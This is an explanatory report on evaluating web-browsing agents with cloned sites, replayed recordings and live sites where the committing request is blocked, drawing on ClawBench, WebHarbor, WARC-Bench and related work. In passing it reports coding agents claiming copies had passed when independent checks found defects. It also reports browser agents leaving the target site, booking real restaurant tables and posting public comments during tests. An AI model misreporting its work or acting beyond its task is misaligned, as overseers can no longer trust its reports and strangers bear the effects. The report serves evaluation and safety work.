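Xie and colleagues' records suggest that it isn't enough for coding agents to check their own work. The researchers' system freezes each finished copy and gives it to a separate model, which opens the pages afresh and compares them with the evidence and the site contract. This model can't edit the code. About a third of the recorded model fees went on this step.

In 219 cases, the builder reported that the copy had passed. The independent check confirmed this in 56 cases, recorded a failure in 139 and could not be completed in the other 24 because of barriers on the original site. The 139 failures overstate the problem, since the two checks often covered different versions of the copy or different pages. Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in 39 cases across 22 sites. They could show that both checks had examined exactly the same copy in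 only one of these cases.

That case is a copy of a site called Stashmedia. The builder inspected 25 pages and reported no broken images or requests to outside servers, but the independent check found both on three archive pages. In another case, a copy of the website of the accountancy body ACCA, a cookie banner covered 11 of the page's controls and blocked clicks on them. A person would dismiss the banner without thinking, which may be why such faults are easy to miss.

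Suppose the independent check finds that unticking the gym's locker box changes nothing in the copy. If someone has recorded what the original does when a member unticks the box, the builder can fix the copy to match. Otherwise, the builder has to return to the original and record it. Xie and colleagues' system automatically distinguishes these cases. They recorded 18 confirmed repairs on six sites, including a copy of the travel site Ctrip on which login, saved favourites and the reset had all been faulty. They recorded a return to the original on only two sites, and not whether it settled the question, so there is little evidence yet on how well that part works.

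An independent checker who works from the same recordings as the builder can find where the copy departs from them, but can't notice that the copy gets a rule wrong if the recordings don't show that rule.

### What the browser does not reveal

The real gym's server follows a rule T(s, a), like the state machines in the previous section, and the clone follows an imitation of it, T̂(s, a). The recordings show what T̂ should do only for the clicks somebody made, in the account they used, and to the extent that the page displayed the result. The coding agent has to guess the rest. A score on the clone carries over to the real site only if T̂ gives the same results as T wherever they matter to the task.

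Private business rules are the largest gap in cloned sites. In one of WebHarbor's Carvana tasks, the agent finds out what the company would pay for a car in "good" or "excellent" condition at different mileages, then accepts an offer. Carvana's pricing formula is private, so the clone uses made-up prices. These do little harm when the agent only has to compare two figures and report them, but they would matter a great deal in a test of whether it gets the user a good price.

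Fraud checks are also hard to clone. A real site may require a code sent by text message when someone cancels from an unfamiliar device, or block a card after three quick purchases. Garg and colleagues deliberately removed bot detection and CAPTCHAs from REAL. A builder can add a page for entering a code, and should if the original has one, but sites usually keep the conditions that trigger it secret, partly so that fraudsters can't avoid them.

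Personalised ranking is also hard to copy, because the order of a shop's search results may depend on years of the user's purchases and on what other customers bought that morning. A clone can preserve one order, but it can't show how that order would change after the agent's clicks. An instruction like "buy the first one that looks right" may therefore lead to a different product on the real site.

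Cloned sites also lack the real site's other users. On WebHarbor's copy of Thumbtack, a marketplace for household services, one task has the agent ask a cleaner about a future job, send a follow-up question and report both replies. The copy has no real cleaners, so the program has to supply the replies. A real cleaner might answer the next day, misread the question or ask for a photograph of the kitchen.

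Task writers can also introduce guesses. For most WebHarbor sites, contributors listed the main functions, a language model expanded them into workflows based on general knowledge of similar services, and people then reviewed the workflows. A reviewer who compares pages side by side will notice a missing filter, but is unlikely to notice a wrong refund rule unless they have requested a refund.

### How a guessed rule spoils the gym test

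Irreversible actions make this problem worse because the builder can't see what the last click does without taking the action. Suppose the builder records the gym's account page, the discount offer and the final confirmation page, then stops to avoid ending a real membership. The coding agent has to invent what "Confirm" does, so it writes a button that ends the membership and changes nothing else, which is a reasonable guess.

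Suppose that at the real gym, the locker is an extra that ends with the membership unless the member first moves it to a separate contract on the "Lockers" page. One agent cancels the membership straight away. Another reads the help pages, finds the rule and tries to move the locker first.

| Agent | Result on the clone | Result at the real gym |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels straight away | Passes: the membership has ended and the locker is active | Fails: the member loses the locker |
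| Moves the locker to its own contract, then cancels | Fails: the check treats the new contract as a side effect | Succeeds |

The two agents rank in the wrong order on the clone. Neither more runs nor a closer visual match would fix this. The guess is the same in every run, so more runs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The easiest way to find the rule is to check the gym's terms and help pages, which may state it, or to ask the staff, who may answer. Recording a real cancellation is better because it provides the missing before-and-after evidence. If a member who is leaving anyway agrees to be recorded, the builder can get this evidence without causing an unwanted cancellation. This approach fits Microsoft's practice of starting from human recordings.

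A single recording may not reveal a rule's conditions. For example, a gym might let a five-year member cancel for free but charge a first-year member a fee, and the two confirmation pages could look the same. The builder should therefore label each rule in the clone as observed, documented or guessed. If a guessed rule could change the outcome, the evaluator can build two versions of the clone, each with a different plausible rule, and run the agent on both. Getting the right outcome in both versions gives some reassurance. If the agent succeeds in only one, the evaluator knows which rule to check with the gym.

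### Rights in designs and images

A faithful clone copies work that belongs to someone else, and the law on this is unsettled. In the summer of 2025, lawyers for United Airlines sent a takedown notice to AGI, the start-up behind REAL, over a replica of the airline's website that used its name and logo. The company renamed the replica "Fly Unified" and removed the logo, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025). AGI's founder said he was not worried about further action. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the reporter that using such replicas to train AI could infringe copyright, though courts may eventually permit it.

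Copyright may protect a cloned site's text, photographs and perhaps its design. Trademark law protects names and logos, and the site's terms of service may forbid automated copying even where copyright law allows it. Removing the logo, as AGI did, mainly addresses the trademark issue.

The projects take different positions on copying websites. Garg and colleagues rely on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, and say they have no connection to the companies they imitate. WebHarbor downloads images from the original sites or substitutes similar ones, and requires anyone who reuses them to respect the owners' rights. Chae and colleagues recommend cloning only with permission, or from templates made in-house. Xie and colleagues note that a page can be public without anyone having permission to reproduce it, and suggest that future releases could prioritize the software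 that builds the clones over the copied sites.

An evaluator who runs a clone privately takes less legal risk than one who publishes it, though keeping the copy private does not by itself make it lawful. The safest course is to ask the site's owner, who may also be willing to explain the server's rules. If that fails, the evaluator can replace logos and photographs; VeriEnv's builder, for example, used stock photographs. The substitution matters little on a gym's cancellation pages but more in a shop, where the agent may have to recognise a product from its picture.

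Pages recorded inside an account may show someone's address, payment details or messages. Xie and colleagues advise against collecting such data, as well as passwords and cookies. If the builder records a real member's cancellation, they should replace that member's details with an invented member's before adding any of the recording to the clone.

### An acceptance checklist

A clone is ready for its first scored run when someone other than its builder has worked through this list on a frozen copy.

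1. Record the date of capture, the location, language and screen size, and the type of account. Label every rule that affects a task as observed, documented or guessed.
2. Disconnect the clone from the internet and open every page. When Xie and colleagues did this to one of VeriEnv's copies, a weather page failed because it depended on an outside service.
3. Compare the main pages with the original, side by side, on a wide and a narrow screen. Dismiss any banner and check what lies underneath.
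4. Click every control, including those that no task needs. Each should change the database, open a real page or give a reason for refusing.
5. Enter a wrong password, submit an empty form and search for something that does not exist. WebAnything's copy of Cambridge Dictionary, for instance, gave no message when a word was missing.
6. Complete each task by hand through the visible interface, then complete the likely mistakes. The scoring program should pass the first and fail the rest.
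7. Make a change, restart the server and log in again. The change should still be there. WebHarbor's copy of Apple's shop kept the shopping bag after a restart but lost the login.
8. Reset the clone after a successful run, a failed run and a run that stopped halfway. Each time, the database should match the saved original, the browser's storage should be empty and the site's date should be the same.
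9. Search the pages, downloadable files and browser storage for answers, and confirm that ordinary searches return several plausible items.
10. Check that the evaluator may use every logo, photograph and block of text in the copy, and that no real person's details remain.
11. After any repair, freeze the new version and repeat the whole list, because a fix to one page can break another. Save the version number with every score.

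## Recording and restoring state

The builder of a cloned gym site has to write the code behind every button, and may guess some of it wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the real site's responses to the browser and replaying them during the test. The agent then sees the gym's own pages, including the exact wording of the discount offer. But the recording covers only what someone did while making it, and the agent can't actually end a membership because no server is running behind the pages.

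### What an evaluator can record

An evaluator can record network traffic, the browser's state or the server's state. Each restores something different, and the evaluator usually can't get the server's state for someone else's site.

| What to record | What it contains | Available for someone else's site? | What restoring it brings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, in a HAR or WARC file | The browser's requests and the site's responses | Yes, for pages the evaluator can open | The pages seen during the recording |
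| Browser state, in a saved profile or storage file | Cookies, local storage and open pages | Yes, for the evaluator's own browser | The login, if the server still accepts it, and data the site keeps in the browser |
| Server state, in a database copy or virtual machine snapshot | The account's records, uploaded files and running programs | No, unless the owner provides it | The account itself |

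HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web ARChive) are the usual formats for recording network traffic. Both keep the headers and bodies of all requests and responses, along with details such as times (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Web Execution Bundles*). The headers contain information about a message, including cookies, and the body contains its content, such as a web page or a submitted form. Only WARC removes duplicates, but an evaluator can replay either format.

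### How replay works

The method goes back to World of Bits in 2017, for which Shi et al. had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate how to answer them on real websites, and saved the traffic. A replay system today typically works in four steps:

1. A person or an agent uses the real site while a program saves every request with its response.
2. The program gives each stored request a key, built from parts such as its address and its body.
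3. During the test, the program intercepts each request from the agent's browser, computes its key in the same way and looks for a stored request with the same key.
4. If it finds one, it sends the browser the stored response. Otherwise it returns an error, and nothing goes to the real site.

The recording is a list of pairs (rᵢ, pᵢ), where rᵢ is a request and pᵢ is its response. For a new request r, the program returns pᵢ if k(r) = k(rᵢ), where k computes a request's key.

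Many clicks work without a network request. The recording includes the page's code, which runs in the agent's browser as usual, so the agent can open menus, drag sliders and page through a calendar. This makes a replayed page more useful than a screenshot or the fixed snapshots in Mind2Web.

### Why requests fail to match

Suppose the recorder opened the gym's locker page on one day and an agent opens it on the next:

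```
Recorded:  GET /lockers?member=4417&t=1764931200&r=0.5127&session=a81f
New:       GET /lockers?member=4417&t=1765017600&r=0.8840&session=c03e
```

Both requests are for the same page, but only the member number matches. The value `t` is the current time, and `r` is a random number that the page's code adds to stop the browser from reusing an old copy. The session token changes each time the member logs in. If the key includes any of these three values, the program finds no match and the agent gets an error instead of the locker page.

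The remedy is to leave such values out of the key. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), developed at Apple for training agents, automates this. It records an agent's browsing session, plays it back and lists the requests that have no match in the recording. It compares each of these with similar recorded requests to see which values changed, and writes rules for that site to ignore those values. For requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics, it makes up a response. Finally, it plays the session again with the network disconnected. The researchers kept 15,600 recorded environments and tasks this way.

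Leaving too much of a request out of the key is worse than leaving out too little. Suppose the gym's cancellation form sends `end_locker=true` or `end_locker=false`, and the recorder chose `false`. If the key ignores that value, an agent that ends the locker rental by mistake will see a page confirming that the locker is still active. A missing match produces an error that the evaluator can find in the log, but a wrong match looks like normal behaviour. Kar and colleagues' system tries progressively looser matches when the exact one fails. That may be acceptable for training, where one wrong page is a small part of the data, but in a test the evaluator should log every loose match and check it by hand.

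Another way to get matching requests is to set the browser's clock to the time of the recording and use the same random seed in every run. Setting the clock also keeps the pages consistent with the dates in the recording. A travel site recorded in early 2025 might let the agent choose a departure in March 2025, but if the browser's clock is set to December 2026, the site's calendar may block that date as past.

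Replay can return the wrong response even when a request exactly matches a recorded one. An agent might open the gym's account page before and after cancelling, sending identical requests. The real site would show "active" the first time and "cancelled" the second, but a program that only looks up keys can't distinguish the two requests. It could serve the responses in the order they were recorded, but then an agent that opens the account page twice before cancelling would see "cancelled" too early.

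### WARC-Bench and its short tasks

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 438 tasks on recorded web pages. The 200 test tasks all use recordings of real websites, and most of the 238 development tasks use synthetic pages. The real sites include GitHub and the customer-service program Zendesk. The tasks are short steps that might be part of a longer job, such as choosing a date or showing only the open support tickets, and a person can complete each one in one to 20 actions.

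Every run starts from a fresh copy of the recording, so one agent's clicks can't affect the next run, and no agent can change anything on the real site. A short script tests whether the run succeeded. It may check the address of the final page, compare the agent's answer with a reference answer or inspect the page itself, for example to see whether a slider is at 4. These checks suit the tasks because the outcome is visible in the browser, but they could not confirm that a gym's server has ended a membership.

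Srivastava and colleagues list several limits. An interaction fails if nobody recorded it and the stored page code can't produce it. Sites that block robots or use the protection service Cloudflare often can't be recorded at all. Timestamps, random numbers and session identifiers need careful handling.

The best agent in the original experiments, using Claude Sonnet 4, completed 64.8% of the test tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 59.8% and GPT-5 completed 51.3%. All three used the researchers' own harness, which shows the model screenshots. With Anthropic's computer-use harness, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 47.2%, about 18 points lower. Three people who tried the 60 development tasks on real pages completed 87.1% of them. Their failures often came from misreading a long text or writing the answer in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81.7% of the same development tasks, which suggests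 the test set is considerably harder.

These scores date from 2025 and are probably well below what current models would achieve, although nobody seems to have published newer ones. On another web benchmark, WebRetriever, *WebFovea* (2026) lists a success rate of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus is a larger model than Sonnet, so not all of that difference is due to age.

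### Why long tasks leave the recording

An agent is more likely to leave the recording on a longer task. Suppose each step stays within the recording with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that a run of n steps never leaves it is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 90% for five steps, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. To keep 90% of 50-step runs within the recording, the probability for each step would have to be about 0.998.

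Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that has taken an unusual turn is more likely to need another page that nobody recorded. Agents also differ in how much they explore, so a recording favours those that browse like the person or model that made it. A careful agent that reads the gym's help pages before cancelling may get an error because the recording doesn't include them.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by recording several routes from the same starting state, including likely wrong turns. Kar and colleagues kept only sessions in which an agent completed the task offline. This is sensible for training, but a test built that way would leave out tasks the recording agent couldn't solve.

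The evaluator should also count separately the runs that left the recording. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, fails 25 and leaves the recording in the other 15. On a complete site, its score would be between 60%, if all 15 failed, and 75%, if all 15 passed. Dropping those runs gives 71%, but describes only the runs that stayed close to the recorded routes. Reporting the range is more honest. If the range is too wide to be useful, the task is too long for replay.

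### How accurately a recording replays

A replayed page may not behave as it did live, even when every request finds a match. Hantke and colleagues measured this by loading about 10,000 popular websites and replaying the traffic. On the 8,150 sites where every step worked, they counted how often the page's code called certain browser functions for styling and for sending messages between parts of a page.

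| Method | Counts that equalled the live visit | Average difference from the live visit |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a HAR file | 54% | 13.9% |
| Replaying a WARC file | 54% | 13.3% |
| Logging the page's behaviour during the visit | 93% | 0.7% |

In most mismatches, the replayed page made fewer calls than the live one. One cause was advertising, as when a live page fetched an advertisement after a few seconds but the replayed page showed only a static logo. Sites with Cloudflare's bot protection also made fewer calls on replay, probably because the protection depends on a live exchange with Cloudflare's servers. Sometimes a replayed page made more calls, which the researchers attribute to stored responses arriving without network delay.

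These results show that a replayed page may not work even when all its files are in the recording. They don't show that nearly half of replayed pages are broken, since an agent cancelling a membership doesn't need the advertisements, and the researchers didn't have an agent attempt tasks. Someone should complete every task by hand on the replayed site before the first scored run.

The more accurate method in the table can't substitute for replay in an agent test because it records a detailed log of what the browser did during one visit, which an agent can't interact with.

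An old recording can also lose functions in a newer browser. Hantke and colleagues give the example of secure pages that load scripts over an insecure connection. Chromium, the software Chrome is based on, used to run these scripts but now blocks them. An evaluator who plans to reuse a recording should save a copy of the browser with it.

### Why the Wayback Machine is a poor substitute

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, considered using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, to test agents on older designs of the same websites. They decided against it because the archive holds only a finite number of states for each site and returns errors for the rest, limits how quickly users can send requests, and has incomplete coverage. Instead, they built three sites with six versions each, using archived pages as a reference.

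*PixelConfig* (2026) checked 1,000 popular websites and 1,000 health websites for the Meta Pixel, a tracking script, and compared each live site with its latest copy in the archive. The copies lacked about 51% of the live installations on the popular sites and 40% on the health sites. Archived copies could also lack scripts that an agent needs, although it doesn't need this one.

For tasks inside accounts, there is a simpler objection. The archive saves public pages, so it wouldn't contain the gym member's account page.

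### Why a confirmation page proves nothing

When an agent repeats a recorded purchase on a replayed site and presses "Place order", its request matches the stored one, so the browser displays "Order placed" with the order number from the original purchase. No shop has received the agent's request, checked the stock or charged a card, so the page shows only that the two requests had the same key.

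The evaluator can still examine the agent's request, which may contain the right product and address. The request is evidence of what the agent tried to do, but not of how the shop would have responded, such as by declining the card or asking for a code sent by text message.

Restoring the browser causes a similar confusion on a live site. Suppose the evaluator saves the browser's cookies, lets an agent cancel a real gym membership, and then loads the saved cookies for a second run. The browser may be logged in again, but the membership is still cancelled because its record is in the gym's database. A snapshot of the evaluator's whole virtual machine can bring back the open browser with a half-completed form, but it can't restore the membership, because the gym's server is a different computer.

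Saving copies of pages during a run also doesn't make actions reversible. *Web$hell* stores each earlier state of a page so that the agent can reread it, but carries out actions on the live page. If the agent cancelled a membership, it could still read the saved account page showing the membership as active, but the membership would remain cancelled.

REAL is an exception. Its replica sites keep their records in the browser's local storage, so restoring the browser also restores the site. An evaluator should therefore find out where a site keeps its records before relying on a browser reset.

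### Taking a snapshot of a server

An evaluator who runs the site can save the server's state. A database copy is small and quick to restore, but it may leave out uploaded files, the search index and emails waiting to be sent. A virtual machine snapshot saves the whole computer, usually including running programs, but takes more space. For a simple site, the database may be enough. An evaluator can also reset a cloned site with a script, as Chae and colleagues did.

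The server and browser snapshots should come from the same moment. If the server goes back to Monday but the browser keeps Tuesday's cookie, the database has no matching session and the agent is logged out. The safest method is to pause the site, save both, and then restore both before each run. The evaluator should also reset the clock, since a restored server with today's date might immediately send a reminder about an overdue invoice.

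Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email that has left the server, so test servers should deliver all mail to a local mailbox that only the evaluator can read.

An evaluation can also combine replay with a working server. Kar and colleagues use recordings to cover the variety of real pages and synthetic sites for tasks that depend on changing records. *MintAct* (2026) uses the same two sources to train its agent. In the gym example, a recording could test whether the agent finds the cancellation page, and a clone with a database could test whether it cancels the membership but keeps the locker.

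### Personal data in recordings

A recording of a logged-in session can contain almost everything that passed between the member and the gym, including the member's address, invoices and messages to staff. If it includes the login, it may contain the password. It also contains the session cookie, so anyone who has the file may be able to use the account without a password until the session ends. Recording an inbox is worse, because it contains messages from people who never agreed to the recording.

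The best protection is to record an invented person's account. If the recording requires a real account, the owner should log out of every device and change the password as soon as the recording ends. Deleting the cookie from the browser is not enough, because the server may still accept copies of it.

The evaluator then has to remove the personal data without breaking replay. Simply blanking it out often fails. For example, the account page may contain the member number 4417, which the page's code puts into its request for the locker page. If the evaluator blanks the number on the account page but leaves it in the stored request, the two no longer match. These steps avoid most such problems:

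1. Delete traffic that the task doesn't need, such as visitor statistics, and return an empty response if the page requests it.
2. Replace each personal detail with the same invented one everywhere, in addresses, headers and bodies, and in requests as well as responses. If 4417 becomes 9032, it should become 9032 throughout.
3. Keep the format. An email address should still look like one, and a card number should still pass the page's validity check.
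4. Unpack compressed content before searching it, and look for encoded forms of each detail. In a web address, for instance, the @ sign often appears as %40.
5. Replace session tokens with invented ones of the same form, and leave them out of the matching key.
6. Check images and documents by eye. A text search won't find a name in a photograph of a membership card.
7. Update the reference answers. If the evaluator changes an invoice total, a task that asks for the total needs a new answer.
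8. Search the finished file for the original details, then disconnect the network and complete every task again.

The evaluator should redact the recording before the first run, even if the file will stay private. When the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the harness sends that company the text or screenshots of each page the agent opens. The trajectories will contain the same details, and evaluators often share trajectories more widely than the recording.

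## Running on live sites with the final step blocked

A clone may reproduce the gym's rules incorrectly, and a recording covers only the pages someone opened while making it. On the gym's live site, the agent works with the current pages and offers, and the real server responds to its clicks. But the last click would end a real membership. Final-request interception blocks the one network request that would commit the action and saves its contents for grading. Zhang and colleagues built ClawBench, released in April 2026, around this method.

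### How the block works

1. A person completes the task on the real site while the harness records the browser's traffic.
2. The person finds the request that would commit the action and writes a rule that describes it by its address, its method (usually POST, which sends data to a server) and the fields it must contain.
3. The agent attempts the task on the live site. The harness compares each outgoing request with the rule and lets searches, logins and page loads through.
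4. When a request matches, the harness saves its contents, stops it before it reaches the site and ends the run.

The person has to see the committing request to describe it, which would normally mean sending it. To avoid a real cancellation, they can start holding all outgoing requests just before pressing "Confirm", then release the harmless ones one at a time until the committing request appears.

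Here is an invented rule for the gym task, followed by the request that one agent sends:

```
RULE
  address   https://gym.example/api/memberships/*/cancel
  method    POST
  fields    membership_id, end_date, end_locker

REQUEST
  POST https://gym.example/api/memberships/4417/cancel
  {
    "membership_id": 4417,
    "end_date": "2027-01-31",
    "end_locker": true
  }
```

The request matches the rule, so the harness blocks it and the membership stays active. Because the database contains no cancellation, the evaluator grades the request instead of Δ, the list of changed records. The agent found the right page and pressed the right button, but it left the locker box ticked, so `end_locker` is true and the run fails.

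The request shows what the agent asked for, not what the gym would have done. If the gym ends a member's locker rental whenever it cancels the membership, an agent that sends `"end_locker": false` passes the test even though a real member would lose the locker.

A blocking rule that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too broad, because it may let a real cancellation through rather than just spoil one run by stopping a harmless request. It is therefore safer to block on the address and method alone and check the fields afterwards. In one ClawBench run on the delivery service DoorDash, the agent's final request lacked the required cart number. A harness that blocks only complete requests would let such a request through to the site, which might fill in the missing value and accept the order. On sites that use a single address for every operation, the rule also has to check the request's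 contents for the operation's name.

### ClawBench's tasks and scores

ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations, job applications and reviews. Each run starts in a clean browser with a new email address, the details of an invented user and a payment card that doesn't work. The agent has 30 minutes. Its instructions grant permission for everything and tell it not to ask for confirmation. A model judge then compares the agent's run with a person's run of the same task and decides whether the agent passed.

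Zhang and colleagues ran eight models once on every task, all in the same harness, OpenClaw.

| Model | Tasks passed | Median browser actions per run | Average model fees per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
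| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

Sixty-eight of the tasks (44.4%) were not passed by any model, and none was passed by every model. People completed the reference runs in a median of about four and a half minutes, so the tasks were feasible when Zhang and colleagues recorded them.

The scores depend on more than skill at using websites. GPT-5.4 sent no network requests in at least half of its runs, so its 6.5% mostly reflects how seldom it got started in this harness. Zhang and colleagues tagged 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures with one or more causes each. Bot detection was a cause in eight, stopping before the final submission in seven, and trouble with login or sign-up in five. Only four involved the wrong version of a product.

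Nobody seems to have published a higher score on the original tasks. In late July 2026, Steel.dev, which keeps leaderboards for browser agents, still listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 first at 33.3%. It listed 97.0% for the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, which consists mostly of lookups, but that is a different agent, so the tasks don't explain the whole gap. The strongest current models would probably score above 33.3% on ClawBench, though how much higher is unknown.

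Zhang and colleagues have since released a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, scored in two stages. A program first checks whether the agent's final request matched the rule, and a model judge then checks the request's contents. Their leaderboard has only one result, for openrouter-owl-alpha. Its final request matched the rule in 63 tasks (48.5%), but the contents passed in only 24 (18.5%). Without the block, most of its submissions would have reached a company with errors in them. The tasks and the judge both differ from the first set's, so this 18.5% isn't comparable with the 33.3%.

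### How well the block prevents harm

Zhang and colleagues first tested the block on the 153 reference runs by people. It stopped every committing request and no ordinary page loads. The rules came from those same runs, so this is limited evidence of how well the block works on an agent, which may take a different route and send a different request.

The agents' runs are a harder test, but a small one, because the block stopped a request in only 111 of 1,224 runs, on 35 of the 153 tasks. No agent triggered the rule for any of the other 118 tasks.

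The eight models' scores add up to 215 passes, so at least 104 passes ended without a blocked request. Many of these may be harmless, because the judge is also instructed to pass an agent that, for example, does everything correctly and stops where the site requires a phone number. But an agent that committed the action through a request the rule didn't cover would also produce a pass without a block. An evaluator who uses this method should look through every pass that has no blocked request.

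Zhang and colleagues checked the traffic for irreversible actions that the block had missed. The agents sent 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change data. Nearly all were for tracking, protection against bots or reading data. The researchers inspected the 464 that contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" and found none that committed an irreversible action. However, this search would miss any request that committed one without containing such a word.

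On the gym's site, an agent might bypass the rule by asking the help chat to cancel, emailing the gym or using an older version of the form. Agents sometimes leave the site altogether. In one ClawBench run, an agent that was supposed to apply for a flat on Zillow turned to a contact message on another rental site, viewit.ca. A rule written for Zillow's address can't block that message.

In a published case on the insurance comparison site Insurify, it is unclear whether the block worked. The agent sent a request that matched the blocking rule and then reached the page of quotes. The page may have moved on without waiting for the server, or the request may have got through. Evaluators can settle such questions by checking outside the browser whether the action took effect, for example by looking for a confirmation in the test user's inbox.

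### What happens before the last request

Websites save data before the final click. A shop saves the cart and may send an email about it the next day. An application form may save each page as a draft, and a ticket site may hold a seat for ten minutes while the buyer types a card number. Even opening the gym's cancellation page could prompt staff to phone the member.

Carts and saved drafts usually do little harm, but nobody else can book a seat while it is held. If 20 runs each hold a seat for ten minutes, the test keeps seats off sale for more than three hours in total. Evaluators can limit the harm by choosing dates with many free seats and releasing each hold straight after the run.

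ClawBench agents also create an account for the invented user on sites that require one, and the block does not stop those requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the method as a safeguard for particular tasks and say it does not guarantee that browsing has no side effects.

An early request can also trigger the block by mistake. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had put the right items in the bag and was typing the delivery address when the checkout page sent a request with the form half empty, and that request matched the rule. The block may have cut the agent off, because a match is one of the events that end a run in Zhang and colleagues' harness, and the record ends in the middle of the address. Zhang and colleagues present the case as an agent that stopped before the last step. A rule should therefore not match until the person's reference run has passed the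 page where the form saves itself.

### What happens after it

Blocking the final step prevents the evaluator from seeing how the agent would handle the site's response. After the agent clicks "Confirm", the gym's site might show an unpaid balance or a second discount offer, or require the member to click an emailed link within 24 hours. A blocked run can't distinguish the agents that would deal with these from those that would announce success too soon.

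ClawBench's card can't pay for anything, so the test doesn't cover declined cards, codes sent by text message or last-minute price changes. On some sites, the blocked request comes before the payment step. On Soko Glam, for example, it is the request sent by the "Continue to shipping" button.

A harness could return a made-up response to the blocked request so that the agent continues. This would extend the test, but the evaluator would have to guess how the server would respond, as with a cloned site.

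### What ClawBench leaves out

The method works only when a single request commits the action and the evaluator can safely block that request. Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that didn't meet this condition, along with some that agents couldn't finish for other reasons.

| Excluded tasks | What the sample loses |
|---|---|
| Paid subscriptions, and payments with no safe point to block | Most tasks involving gyms, streaming services and software plans |
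| Account settings that no single request controls | Privacy, security and notification switches that take effect at once |
| Chains of irreversible steps | Procedures that send or publish something at several stages |
| Mandatory phone codes or identity documents | Much of banking and government |
| Sites that were unavailable or closed to the evaluator's region | Many local services in other countries |

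The remaining tasks are mostly things a new customer does, such as placing a first order, requesting a quote or sending an application. The accounts have little history, because each run starts with a clean browser and a new email address. The gym request would not qualify, because it needs an existing paid subscription.

These exclusions matter most for people who want an agent to manage accounts they already have. An agent that scores 33.3% on ClawBench might succeed in more than a third of such tasks, because long-standing customers meet fewer sign-up forms, or in less than a third, because old accounts contain more that the agent could get wrong.

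### Test accounts, refunds and supervised runs

The evaluator has to let the request through to see what happens after the last click. Several methods can limit the damage, but each still burdens someone.

| Method | What the evaluator pays | What others bear |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the final request | Work on a rule for each task | The site serves a customer who will never buy |
| Test account on the real site | Each purchase or subscription | The site serves an artificial customer, and other users may deal with one |
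| Cancelling or refunding afterwards | Fees and anything the seller won't refund | The seller loses time, stock or a booking slot |
| Supervised run on a real account | The supervisor's time | The account's owner risks a mistake |

A test account is one the evaluator opens on the target site only for the test. In the gym example, the evaluator would join, rent a locker and let the agent cancel the membership. This shows the actual rule about lockers, including any charge that appears a month later. But each run uses up a membership, so at $40 a month for the membership and locker, 20 runs cost at least $800. Twenty people joining and leaving in a week may also look like fraud, so asking the gym first would be sensible.

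Evaluators can limit harm and expense by using test accounts on both sides of an exchange. An agent can email another test account, share a file with it or book a meeting with it. The messages are still irreversible, but they do no harm because no outsider receives anything. On a marketplace, the evaluator can list an item and have the agent buy it, though the site will probably keep its commission.

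An agent's actions can affect strangers even if the evaluator reverses them afterwards. Wu and Marshall (2025), in *The Current State of Browser Agents*, describe tests with WebBench, their company's set of more than 5,000 tasks on nearly 500 live sites. They got notifications that agents had booked restaurant tables in their names, and cancelled the bookings. Until then, the restaurants could not offer those tables to anyone else. Another agent commented on a Medium article, and its comment became the most-liked one on the article. The evaluator could delete such a comment, but the people who had read and liked it had already taken part in the test without knowing.

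If the plan includes a refund, the evaluator should make one purchase by hand and get it refunded before any agent does. That will show how long the refund takes, what it doesn't cover and whether the seller objects.

In a supervised run, a person watches the agent and can stop it, so the run can use a real account with its full history. Preferably, the account's owner wants the task done anyway, such as a member who is leaving the gym. But supervision takes a lot of time. If each of ClawBench's 1,224 runs lasted as long as its model's median, watching them all would take about 250 hours.

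Supervision can also inflate an agent's score. Wu and Marshall found that autonomous agents scored lower on tasks that change something than on lookups, by 50% or more, while the score of OpenAI's Operator, working with human help, fell by about 10%. These are rough figures for agents from 2025, and Operator differed from the others in more than its supervision. Still, a supervisor who corrects a wrong date helps the agent pass, so supervisors should intervene only to prevent harm, and the evaluator should count each intervention as a failure.

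An evaluator could also combine these methods by blocking the last request in most runs and letting it through in a few on test accounts. They could then check that the server does what they inferred from the blocked requests.

### When a site turns the agent away

A live site may block an automated browser, in which case the run measures the site's defences as much as the agent. *WebHarbor* reports that bot detection stopped about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in its experiments. That rate depends on the agent, the network and the date, so it doesn't apply to other tests.

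*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) examines how sites can recognise agents. The researchers built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, then recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven agents and 546 visits by students. Details such as the browser version and screen size were of limited use because the agents' browsers often looked alike. Differences in how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse separated them much better. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while the protection service Cloudflare detected only one.

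*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) classified visitors by their behaviour and by signs in their network traffic, such as the timing of requests and how the browser sets up an encrypted connection. The classifier identified every visitor correctly in a test with people, ordinary web crawlers and six agents. Both studies used the researchers' own websites and only a few agents, so accuracy would probably be lower on a busy public site. Still, they show that a site can identify an agent that never announces itself, and that two agents may get different treatment on the same page.

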